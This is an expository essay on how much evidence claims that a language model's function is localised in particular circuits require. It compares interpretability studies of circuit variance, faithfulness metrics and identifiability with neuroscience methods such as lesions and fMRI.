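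Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size. When Mahale left size out of the statements, the flip rate fell to 57.3%. When the comparison was also restricted to circuits with the same number of connections, it fell to 27.1%. However, this last figure is an average over very different cases. The circuits with 5,000 or more connections, about a third of the total, all produced the same statement. A circuit that large can hardly avoid including most of the model's components, so the agreement is nearly automatic. The figures for each size imply that, among circuits of 2,000 connections or fewer, two of the same size disagree about 45% of the time. (These statements still mentioned the number of components, but at a fixed size that made almost no difference to the overall rate.)

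At a fixed size, discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones, with a flip rate of 27.5% compared with 42.3%. When sizes were pooled, random circuits with the same mix of sizes seemed more consistent than the discovered ones, with a flip rate of 67.7%. The pooled figure can mislead because a random circuit with at least 1,000 connections touches every component, so all random circuits that large produced the same statement.

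The circuits also gave correct answers on different prompts. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but two coins agree half the time without having anything in common. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it was 0.015.

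Many of the circuits can barely do the task, so their disagreement is less damaging than it sounds. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy at that size was about 51%, compared with 50% for choosing between the two names at random. Over half of the circuits that passed did so on comprehensiveness, which normally measures the harm done by removing a circuit, not what the circuit can do alone. An analyst who also required the circuit to perform the task would reject many of them, and the rest might agree more.

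The flip rate also weights all settings equally, though few analysts would choose among them at random, and two options that are defensible separately may work poorly together. No single choice explains the disagreement. Fixing the measure of success lowered the flip rate most, but only to 59.4%, and fixing the sample of prompts barely changed it. The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model.

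Mahale proposes that a circuit-based claim should count as evidence only if a large majority of defensible analyses produce it, with 80% as the most lenient threshold. None of the six kinds of statement passed, and the most consistent reached 72.9%. Under this rule, analysts must show how much their claim depends on their choices, but the rule also favours vague claims, such as that the behaviour "involves some attention heads", which would pass easily but localise almost nothing.

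### Different connections, same computation

Two circuits can have different connections but compute the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task in five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model should produce the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixture of all four. They ran the same search program three times for each model and word set, producing 75 circuits.

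In the largest model, circuits found with words from the same frequency band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and circuits from different bands by 36.6%. Repeating the search with new words from one band would therefore have produced most of the difference between the circuits for rare and common words.

The circuits had much more in common when the researchers compared what each circuit could do. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Connections found for only one band could do nothing by themselves, but adding them to the connections shared by every band improved performance on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band.

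Finding no difference is more convincing if the test can detect one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and their method detected the difference. But the copying study could have missed advantages of less than about 1–3 percentage points. Its circuits were also not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger.

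Mahale's low kappa need not contradict these results, because the two studies compared different kinds of circuit. Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed, and in the four larger models every circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Among circuits that perform the task this well, a difference in connections is weak evidence of a different mechanism. Mahale varied the search method too and included circuits that hardly worked.

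Neither study supports treating the exact list of connections from one search as *the* circuit. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. In the copying task, 85–100% of the connections in the best-known copying mechanism appeared in the circuits for all the bands, so claims about that mechanism are much better supported than claims about the whole circuit.

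They also found a problem with the usual test for scoring circuits, which keeps all of a head's outgoing connections even if the circuit includes only one. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections listed in the circuit. A high faithfulness score may therefore belong to a much larger circuit than the one the researcher describes.

### When rewording changes the circuit

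*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three ways results can vary. The circuit may change with a new sample of prompts, it may change when the prompts are reworded, and a single circuit's faithfulness may vary from prompt to prompt.

Changing how the program scores connections reduced the variation between samples. The usual method moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in the activation. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there, while the gradient is 0.2 in the first step and 5 in the second. The usual score is 2.6 × 1 = 2.6, which comes mostly from a step where the activation did not change. The new method multiplies each gradient by the change in that step, giving 0.2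 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 0.2. Circuits found with the new method overlapped between samples at least as much as those found with the usual one, and often more.

Faithfulness was defined as the circuit's effect divided by the model's effect, with 1 as the ideal, and most of its variation between prompts was a side effect of this division. If the circuit's effect is 0.11 and the model's is 0.01, the ratio is 11, which is far from the ideal even though the effects differ by only 0.1. If they are 0.6 and 0.8, the ratio is 0.75, which is much closer to 1 even though the difference is twice as large. Very bad scores usually came from prompts where the model's own effect was close to zero.

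Rewording was a harder problem. In GPT-2 small, the sentence patterns used to test subject-verb agreement fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can be worded in endless ways.

Low overlap alone cannot establish that the model uses different mechanisms, because Makou and colleagues' results show that circuits with different connections can do the same work. However, circuits with almost no overlap differ much more than the circuits for rare and common words. Wu and colleagues also report a case in which a circuit found on one sentence was used to encourage plural verbs in another, but encouraged singular ones. Testing every circuit on every sentence pattern would show how common such failures are. Until then, a claim about "the agreement circuit"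 should name the sentence patterns tested.

### Formal tests and random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the requirements for an ideal circuit into three statistical tests. The *equivalence* test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to score higher on any given prompt. The *independence* test checks whether the model's scores with the circuit removed are still related to the full model's scores. The *minimality* test checks whether the circuit contains connections that matter no more than connections added at random.

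They tested two circuits that researchers had built into models by design and four that researchers had found in trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Copying a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

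The built-in circuits show that a real circuit can pass all three tests. Failures are harder to interpret, because a circuit can fail over a trivial difference. The equivalence test considers how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but not by how much. A circuit that scores 0.01 lower on every prompt therefore fails, although it behaves almost identically to the model. A circuit that is sometimes far too high and equally often far too low would pass. Using few prompts also makes passing easier, because a circuit passes whenever the test finds no significant violation. Reporting the size of each violation would avoid both problems.

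Shi and colleagues also proposed more lenient tests that compare a circuit with random ones, for example by checking whether it is more faithful than 90% of random circuits of the same size. Such a test is usually easy to pass. In the indirect-object task, information has to pass through several components in a row. If a random circuit contains 1% of a model's connections, the chance that it contains all four connections in a particular chain is 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million. There are many possible chains, but most random circuits will still carry almost none of the necessary information. All 75 of Makou and colleagues' circuits beat all 100 of the random circuits they were compared with, including circuits that shared little with one another.

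The choice of random circuits determines how hard the comparison is. A harder baseline would include only circuits that connect the input to the output. A still harder one would keep most of the proposed circuit and replace a few of its components at random, to test whether those components matter.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

Even if a circuit passes every test, another circuit with different components and a different algorithm might pass them too. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asking whether the field's standard criteria allow only one explanation.

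The problem appears even in a network with four hidden units. Its task is to output 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1:

| Inputs (A, B) | Unit 1: A or B | Unit 2: A and B | Unit 3: A but not B | Unit 4: B but not A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network adds units 1, 3 and 4, subtracts unit 2, and answers 1 if the total is above ½. The totals are 0, 2, 2 and 0, so every answer is correct. If a researcher sets units 3 and 4 to zero, the totals become 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the answers are still correct. Setting units 1 and 2 to zero gives the same totals.

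One researcher could therefore report that units 1 and 2 compute the answer by checking that at least one input is on but not both. Another could report that units 3 and 4 compute it by checking whether only the first input is on or only the second. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but they share no units and use different algorithms. The completeness test would show here that each report leaves out a circuit, since removing either one leaves the network's answers unchanged.

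Completeness does not resolve a disagreement about how to interpret a single circuit. Suppose two units compute u = 2A + B and v = A + 2B, where A and B are each 0 or 1. The output is |u − v|, which is 1 when exactly one input is on. A researcher could read u ≥ 1 as "A or B" and v = 3 as "A and B", or read u = 2 as "A but not B" and v = 2 as "B but not A". Both readings correctly describe the units on every input and lead to the right output.

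Patching can rule out such readings. Copying u from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) gives an output of 3. Under the second reading it should be 0, because neither input is on alone in either run. Copying u from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (1, 1) also gives 3, but under the first reading it should be 0. So neither reading describes how the units work under intervention.

Méloux and colleagues found that patching does not always identify a single explanation of how a network works. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on the same task and examined every possible sub-network. Many of these performed the task perfectly, and each allowed several interpretations. They then used patching to test two different algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, each at more than one location. The exhaustive search was possible because the network was so small. In a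 language model, researchers can check only a tiny fraction of the alternatives, so finding one explanation that fits is weak evidence that no other does.

One reply is that an explanation does not have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or let someone control it. On this view, both circuits in the four-unit network are acceptable if the purpose is to predict its answers.

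The reply works only for some purposes. Removing only units 1 and 2 would not disable the four-unit network's ability, however well that circuit predicted the answers. A researcher who adopts the pragmatic view therefore needs to state the purpose and test the circuit on it. The view also does not support a claim that a function is located in one place, since both circuits would meet its standard. To defend that claim, a researcher has to use stricter criteria or combine several kinds of evidence, and Méloux and colleagues also consider both of these options.

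### A processor with a known design

Researchers can judge a method more directly by applying it to a system whose workings they already know. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and early games consoles. They used a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

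"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports removing one transistor at a time from a simulated processor and checking whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. No transistor is specialised for a game. Transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which one game may need when another does not. A careless researcher could still have announced a "Donkey Kong transistor", because removing some transistors stopped only one game.

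Recording activity was equally misleading. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none of the five transistors they showed was directly related to brightness. They suggest the tuning probably reflected different stages of the game. When they averaged activity over parts of the chip, much as a brain scan does, they found rhythms like those in brains but learned little from them about how the chip computes.

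The other methods did somewhat better. A search for patterns shared by many transistors found the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. A method for inferring how parts of the chip influence one another correctly identified some connections but missed others.

The lesion result is strong evidence against inferring that a part is specialised for a behaviour because the behaviour stops without it. It is weaker evidence against lesion studies in general, because each game uses many operations and the experiment therefore lacked the control conditions that a good study would include. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a program repeating a single mathematical operation might have given more meaningful results, but add that experimenters can rarely isolate one operation in a brain either.

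They also accept that removing larger pieces, such as a whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier thought experiment, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged with a hammer and finds that those with faulty displays share damage to the video card. She has correctly localised a function, but still can't explain how the computer produces a picture. Jonas and Kording consider localisation only a first step towards that kind of understanding, so part of their criticism does not apply to someone who claims only to have found where a function is.

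The analogy is limited because a mammal's brain has far more specialised parts than this chip, as the study notes, and can partly compensate for damage. The study shows that these methods can mislead, but the proportion of false results would differ in a brain.

### Models built around a known circuit

Interpretability researchers can run the same kind of check on transformers. A program called Tracr turns a short algorithm into transformer weights, so researchers know which component performs each step. InterpBench is a collection of small, partly artificial models, each with a specified circuit.

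In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether faithfulness scores favour the better of two circuits. They used ten InterpBench models and, in ordinary language models, four tasks for which other researchers had already proposed circuits, including the indirect-object task.

They started with the known or proposed circuit and replaced some of its components with others, keeping the size the same. They scored each altered circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by comparing its probabilities for the next word with the model's. On 100 new prompts, they then measured how often the circuit's top answer matched the model's. A pair was *misranked* if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched fewer answers. Their counts for pairs of altered circuits work out as follows:

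| Ablation used to score faithfulness | Misranked, ordinary models | By 5 points or more | Misranked, InterpBench | By 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values from other prompts | 5.7% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Average values | 15.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 2.2% |
| Zeros | 32.1% | 21.0% | 33.2% | 23.2% |

Results were worst in comparisons with a known circuit. In one InterpBench model, zero ablation misranked 72% of these pairs, and the circuit it ranked higher matched fewer answers than the other, by an average of 61 percentage points.

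Serious mistakes were rare with values from other prompts. Many of the smaller ones may be due to chance, because a 95% match rate on 100 prompts has a standard error of about two percentage points. The two measures can also disagree for a legitimate reason. Suppose the model gives two names probabilities of 51% and 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% is very close to the model but picks the wrong name. One that gives them 99% and 1% picks the right name, but its probabilities are far off.

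The case against zero ablation is more persuasive, though the comparison is slightly unfair to it. Geng and colleagues always measured matching answers by replacing everything outside the circuit with values from other prompts, which could favour scores based on the same replacements. This effect seems unlikely to explain all of the large gap in the table.

They attribute the mistakes to the replacements. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model. Ablation changes those signals, so a circuit can score well because it works with the artificial ones. To test this, they restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits for 100 misranked pairs. For 96 of the pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking both on the prompts used to find it and on new ones. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so the evidence would be much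 weaker if a similar search could reverse correct rankings just as often.

The same problem affects circuits found by automated search. Faithfulness measured with values from other prompts misranked 13% to 24% of pairs of circuits in the ordinary models, depending on the search program. The average loss was one or two percentage points, because most of the circuits were similarly good. Pooled over the four programs, the misranking rate was 18.0% in the ordinary models and 8.7% in the InterpBench models, whose circuits are known. A method's error rate on models with known circuits may therefore underestimate its error rate on other models.

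Matching the model's answers does not identify the right circuit either. In one InterpBench model, the known circuit matched 97.8% of the answers, while circuits of the same size found by one of the search programs matched 100%. A researcher who picked the circuit with the most matching answers would reject the one the designers built into the model.

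## Differences between brains and models that change the standard of proof

Interpretability researchers can build a transformer around a known circuit and check whether their methods find it, which nobody can do with a brain. Several other differences also affect how much evidence a localisation claim needs. Some make a claim about a model easier to support than the same claim about a brain, and others make it harder.

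### Blood oxygen and exact activations

Researchers who make localisation claims from fMRI assume that a rise in the BOLD signal means more neural activity. This assumption depends on blood flow rising by more than oxygen use. If flow rose by less, the signal could fall while neural activity increased. In a standard model of the BOLD signal, a 23% rise in oxygen use with only a 5% rise in flow lowers the signal by 1.3%.

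Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, tried to measure how often this happens. They scanned 40 people during mental arithmetic and an easy control task, and estimated for each voxel

oxygen use = blood flow × share of oxygen extracted × oxygen content of arterial blood

In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, estimated oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. This was true of 31% of the voxels whose signal rose and 66% of those whose signal fell. Some voxels had a higher signal when people recalled events from their own lives and a lower one during arithmetic, but their estimated oxygen use rose in both tasks, by 3.5% and 1.7% respectively. In a second experiment with 10 people and matched voxel sizes, the share of voxels with opposite changes was also 40%.

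The main objection is that the estimates of oxygen use are very noisy. Epp and colleagues classified each voxel by the direction of its median change across people, without testing whether that direction was reliable. Suppose oxygen use in a voxel really rises by 1%, and the estimates vary between people with a standard deviation of 10%. The average over 40 people has a standard error of 1.6%, so it will be negative about 26% of the time. In a simulation by Huth (2026), moderate noise made about 40% of voxels appear opposed even though the underlying signals always agreed.

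Goltermann and colleagues (2026), in *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, reanalysed the data from 38 of the 40 people. In 77.2% of the voxels with a BOLD change, the change in oxygen use was not significantly different from zero. The rest of the voxels split very differently for increases and decreases:

| BOLD signal | Oxygen use moved the same way | Oxygen use moved the opposite way | No significant change in oxygen use |
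|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 26.0% | 0.4% | 73.6% |
| Fell | 1.7% | 14.6% | 83.7% |

A reviewer of Goltermann and colleagues' paper pointed out that a non-significant change is not evidence of no change. The reanalysis therefore leaves the question open for most voxels, but it does remove most of the support for the 40% figure.

The calculation may also have biased the results towards disagreement between the BOLD signal and oxygen use. To reduce noise, Epp and colleagues calculated the change in oxygen extraction from the BOLD signal itself, with a higher signal implying less extraction. If the scanner fails to detect a rise in blood flow, a BOLD increase will look like a fall in oxygen use. With the study's average values, a voxel with a 0.37% BOLD increase and no detected change in flow would appear to use roughly 2% less oxygen.

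Other evidence supports the doubts about BOLD decreases. *Task-evoked deactivations* reports a separate experiment in which glucose use in the posterior cingulate rose during a task, while the BOLD signal there was unchanged or fell. According to *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI*, researchers widely accept that BOLD increases come from excitatory activity, but the origin of decreases remains unclear.

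A contrast between two conditions can be positive because the signal rises in one or because it falls in the other, and the difference matters for localisation. If a region's signal rises by 0.4% for faces and stays level for objects, it is reasonable to infer that the region does extra work when faces appear. If the signal stays level for faces and falls by 0.4% for objects, the contrast is identical, but the region may not be doing any extra work for faces. A brain-imaging paper should therefore report each condition against a baseline as well as the difference between them.

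An activation in a language model is the number that later parts of the model receive, rather than a proxy for some other quantity. Running the same prompt twice gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, so a researcher gains nothing by repeating measurements and averaging them. A hundred prompts run ten times each are still a hundred observations, and counting them as a thousand would make the t statistic about three times too large.

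Exact measurement does not remove variation from prompt to prompt, which can be as large as the variation between people in a scanner.

### What the sample represents

A brain-imaging study usually samples people, and a larger sample supports a firmer claim about people in general. In a study of models, "n = 10,000" normally means 10,000 prompts rather than 10,000 models.

Suppose a researcher ablates head 7 in layer 9 of a model, and its refusal rate on 10,000 harmful requests falls from 90% to 40%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. This is excellent evidence that the head matters for refusing requests of that kind in that model. In a second model, trained the same way from different random starting weights, refusal might depend on a head in layer 11, or on twenty heads that each contribute a little. Testing the first model on another 90,000 requests would provide no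 evidence about which heads matter in the second.

Saha and colleagues trained a softplus network and a tanh network on the same tasks. In the softplus network, 74% of units were specialised for one of the two tasks compared, against 30% in the tanh network. Ablating groups of units separated the two tasks only in the softplus network. Someone who had studied only that network, however many trials they used, might have concluded that these tasks naturally occupy separate units.

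What a researcher varies determines how far the claim extends:

| New data | What a consistent result supports |
|---|---|
| More prompts from the same templates | A claim about prompts of that form in this model |
| Different wordings and topics | A claim about the behaviour in this model |
| Models trained from different random weights | A claim about this design and training data |
| Models from different developers | A claim about language models more broadly |

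Prompts built from a few templates can make even the narrowest kind of claim look too certain. Suppose an effect averages 0.2, varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.3, and varies between prompts from the same template with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher writes five templates and fills each with 2,000 different names. Treating the 10,000 prompts as independent gives a standard error of about 0.01 and t = 19. But the standard error for new templates is

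√(0.3² ÷ 5 + 1² ÷ 10,000) = 0.13

so t is only about 1.5. Ten thousand templates with one prompt each would have justified the first figure.

For claims about retrained models, each training run counts as one observation, like one person in a study that scans each participant many times. If the effect appears in all of five runs, the result rules out, at the 5% level, that fewer than 55% of such runs would produce it. Ruling out a rate below 90% takes 29 successes in 29 runs. Few laboratories could train a large model that often, so most claims about large models must be limited to the particular models tested. Testing several sizes of one developer's model provides less evidence than testing the same number of independently developed models, because the sizes usually share much of their design and training data.

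The analysis method can add its own sampling variation. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that separately trained sparse autoencoders can learn different individual features that occupy the same subspace. A claim about one latent may therefore depend on the autoencoder's random initialisation as well as on the model.

A study of a single model can still be useful. A developer who wants to know whether its own model can be made to stop refusing needs evidence about that model, and results from other models are only indirectly relevant. Neuroscientists rarely want a conclusion about one person, except before surgery. The number of models a study needs therefore depends on the claim, and a claim about "language models" is too broad if only one was tested.

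### Interventions without surgery

Neuroscientists often have to accept weaker causal evidence because they cannot choose where a stroke falls or which patients receive electrodes.

Model researchers face no such limits. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by an interpretability researcher, begins its list of advantages over neuroscience with the ability to record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as researchers like. It urges them to exploit these advantages "as ruthlessly as possible".

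Millière and Buckner count X as a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while every other variable stays fixed. Nobody can change one brain region while holding the others fixed, but researchers can do the equivalent in a transformer by saving the activations of every other component and writing them back in, which is how they measure direct effects.

A study that localises a function in a model from responses or probes alone is hard to excuse if the researchers had access to the weights. They needed that access to read the activations, and ablating the component usually takes little more computation than recording them did. Researchers might reasonably stop at correlation when they are searching for candidates or claiming only that a layer carries some information. But if a paper claims that a component contributes to behaviour, leaving out an intervention such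 as ablation should count against it more heavily than it would in brain imaging.

Researchers can also run controls on a model that would be impossible on a patient's brain. To find out how unusual the effect of ablating a proposed set of units is, they can ablate 1,000 random sets matched to it in size and typical activation. If ablating the proposed set does more damage than ablating any of the random sets, p is 1 in 1,001.

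However, because models are so easy to intervene on, researchers can try thousands of components and report the one with the most dramatic effect. That component then needs to be tested on prompts not used in the search, just as a brain region found with a localiser needs to be tested on separate data. The measured effect of an ablation may also include self-repair, where other components compensate, or a reaction to unnatural activations, so a single ablation does not establish what the component normally does.

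### Neighbouring voxels and numbered units

Neighbouring patches of cortex tend to respond to similar things, and a given function tends to fall in roughly the same place in different people. One proposed explanation, from a contributor to the online discussion *the case for radical optimism about interpretability*, is that widespread computations use energy, so the brain benefits from keeping them concentrated. Long connections also take up space and material.

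The strength of evidence a localisation claim needs depends on how probable the claim was before the experiment. Suppose a new study reports a face-selective patch in the fusiform gyrus, and earlier work gives the claim an initial probability of 30%. If the new data have a Bayes factor of 20, the probability rises to 90%. Suppose another study reports that a unit in a language model detects sarcasm, and the only prior information is that perhaps one unit in a thousand does so. The same Bayes factor raises the probability to only 2%. Reaching 90% would take a Bayes factor of about 9,000, although researchers can run enough prompts that a real effect may well meet that standard.

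A transformer has some anatomy. Its layers process information in order, so "early" and "late" mean something, and each attention head has its own weights. But the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. If a programmer swapped neurons 812 and 4,090 in a perceptron, along with their connections, the model would behave identically. It would therefore make no sense to blur the activations of neighbouring units or look for clusters of adjacent ones, as fMRI software does with voxels.

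For the residual stream, even the choice of units is partly arbitrary. Suppose one unit responds only to harmful requests and another only to French, so the two features are the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the activations by 45° turns these into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and both units now respond to both features. If x is the vector, R the rotation and W the weights of a component that reads the stream, then changing the weights to WRᵀ cancels the rotation:

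(WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx

The component computes exactly what it did before. With matching changes to the components that write to the stream, and to the rescaling steps, the whole model gives the same outputs, yet the claim "unit 1 detects harmful requests" has gone from true to false. The claim that some direction in the layer detects them is true in both versions. (Training does not treat the coordinates perfectly equally, as the outlier units in some models show.)

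The neurons inside a perceptron are more plausible natural parts than the coordinates of the residual stream, because the perceptron applies a nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero, to each neuron separately. Rotating the neurons' values before that step would generally change the result in a way that later weights could not simply undo. A researcher who makes a claim about single units therefore has a better reason to choose these neurons.

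Searching over directions instead of units can help, but it also makes chance matches more likely, because a layer has a few thousand units and unlimited directions. A search over directions therefore has even more need of new prompts and a random-network baseline.

The choice between units and directions also matters for brains. Saha and colleagues note that extensive studies of the human language network have failed to find voxels that reliably separate grammar from meaning. This is good evidence that the two don't occupy separate voxel-sized patches of tissue, but much weaker evidence that the brain processes them together, since they could depend on different patterns across the same voxels.

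### A model with a cortical sheet

Some researchers now train networks that do have a spatial layout. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, took an existing model that accepts images, sound and text, and gave every unit a position on one flat sheet. They then continued training it on about 4,500 videos to minimise

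total loss = task loss + α × spatial loss

The task loss keeps the outputs close to those of the original model. The spatial loss, weighted by α, is lower when nearby units respond similarly and distant ones do not. The researchers call the result Topo-Omni.

Researchers applied localisers from human brain imaging to a model and found clusters of units selective for faces, scenes, objects, written words and speech. Across ten kinds of video, the average response of the face units correlated at 0.88 with that of the human face area. When they suppressed the most face-selective 10% of units in the vision part of the model, it could hardly identify faces, but its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects was largely unchanged. Suppressing the units for any of those other categories left face identification almost intact.

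The suppression results are good causal evidence that this model needs a particular group of units for faces and largely doesn't need them for the other categories tested. The clustering is weaker evidence of specialisation, because the researchers trained the model with a spatial loss that made its units cluster. Any responses smoothed over a sheet will form clumps, as noise does in a blurred brain scan. The separate clusters for faces and scenes are still informative, because the training did not use category labels.

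A version trained without the spatial loss reproduced the human response profiles about as well as the version trained with it. The two also predicted activity in the human face area almost equally well, with correlations of 0.742 and 0.740 for one part of it. The layout therefore seems to change where the selective units are more than what they respond to. To show that the layout also makes functions easier to separate, someone would have to suppress the face units in both versions and find a less specific effect in the one trained without the spatial loss.

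Topo-Omni also illustrates the problem with sample size. The test for face preference compared responses across 339 units and gave t = 27.4. The units all belong to one model, whose training encouraged neighbours to respond alike, so they are far from 339 independent observations. The selectivity was modest, at 0.36 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, someone guessing from one such response whether a video showed a face would be right about 57% of the time.

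The researchers also limited their search for visual regions to the vision part of Topo-Omni's sheet, following the practice in human studies of restricting the search by anatomy. Without that restriction, selective units also appeared in the language part. The results therefore support the claim that Topo-Omni has face-selective units in its vision part, but not that it has them only there.

They also used the model to look for new selective regions in the human brain. Groups of videos that activated similar parts of the model's sheet led them to search for areas selective for animals and for natural landscapes, and they found candidates in the prefrontal cortex of people watching films. The evidence for these candidates comes from one dataset and includes no intervention. Hu and colleagues argue that a mechanism found in a model only provides hypotheses about the world outside it, which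 must be tested with independent evidence, and the brain scans are a first test of this kind.

### Whether brain functions are the right categories

The case for borrowing from neuroscience is strongest for methods of inference. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett and colleagues reviewed techniques that each field could take from the other, and Vilas and colleagues based an interpretability framework on lessons from cognitive neuroscience. Hu and colleagues add the historical argument that research on image-recognition networks repeated much of neuroscience's path. Neuroscientists first thought that neurons responding to faces explained how the brain represents objects, then turned to patterns across populations of neurons. Researchers studying image-recognition networks began with units that seemed to detect objects and later found that selectivity was a poor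 guide to importance.

Control conditions, separate test data and double dissociations rely on statistics and logic, so they should also work on models. Methods such as cluster inference, which depend on a property of brains, need a new justification for each model.

It is less clear that researchers should look for the same functions. Millière and Buckner point out that a psychological test is valid only if certain assumptions hold about how people solve its problems. Kosinski found in 2023 that GPT-3, an early large language model, did about as well as nine-year-olds on standard stories about false beliefs. Ullman then made small changes to the stories that should not affect someone who understands beliefs, and performance dropped considerably. Newer models may handle the changed stories, but Ullman also argued that even a model that matched people on them might be doing something different.

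In people, other evidence suggests that theory of mind is a distinct ability, including its early appearance in childhood and its separation from general intelligence. A language model offers no evidence from childhood development, and it may have learned from thousands of versions of the false-belief test. A localiser built from false-belief stories could therefore find units that respond to a familiar type of story or keep track of objects. If ablating those units has little effect on other social tasks, the model may lack a localised theory of mind, or "theory of mind" may be the wrong name for anything it does.

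The domain-specific neurons that Han and colleagues found are the best evidence against this doubt. When they grouped tasks by shared neurons, the groups largely matched divisions already known from brains, so human categories are unlikely to be useless for models. But they chose the 46 tasks with those four domains in mind, so a division that cuts across them would have been hard to see. A fairer test would take a broad collection of tasks that nobody had sorted beforehand, group them by shared neurons, and check whether these groups or the human categories better predict which new tasks fail when those neurons are ablated.
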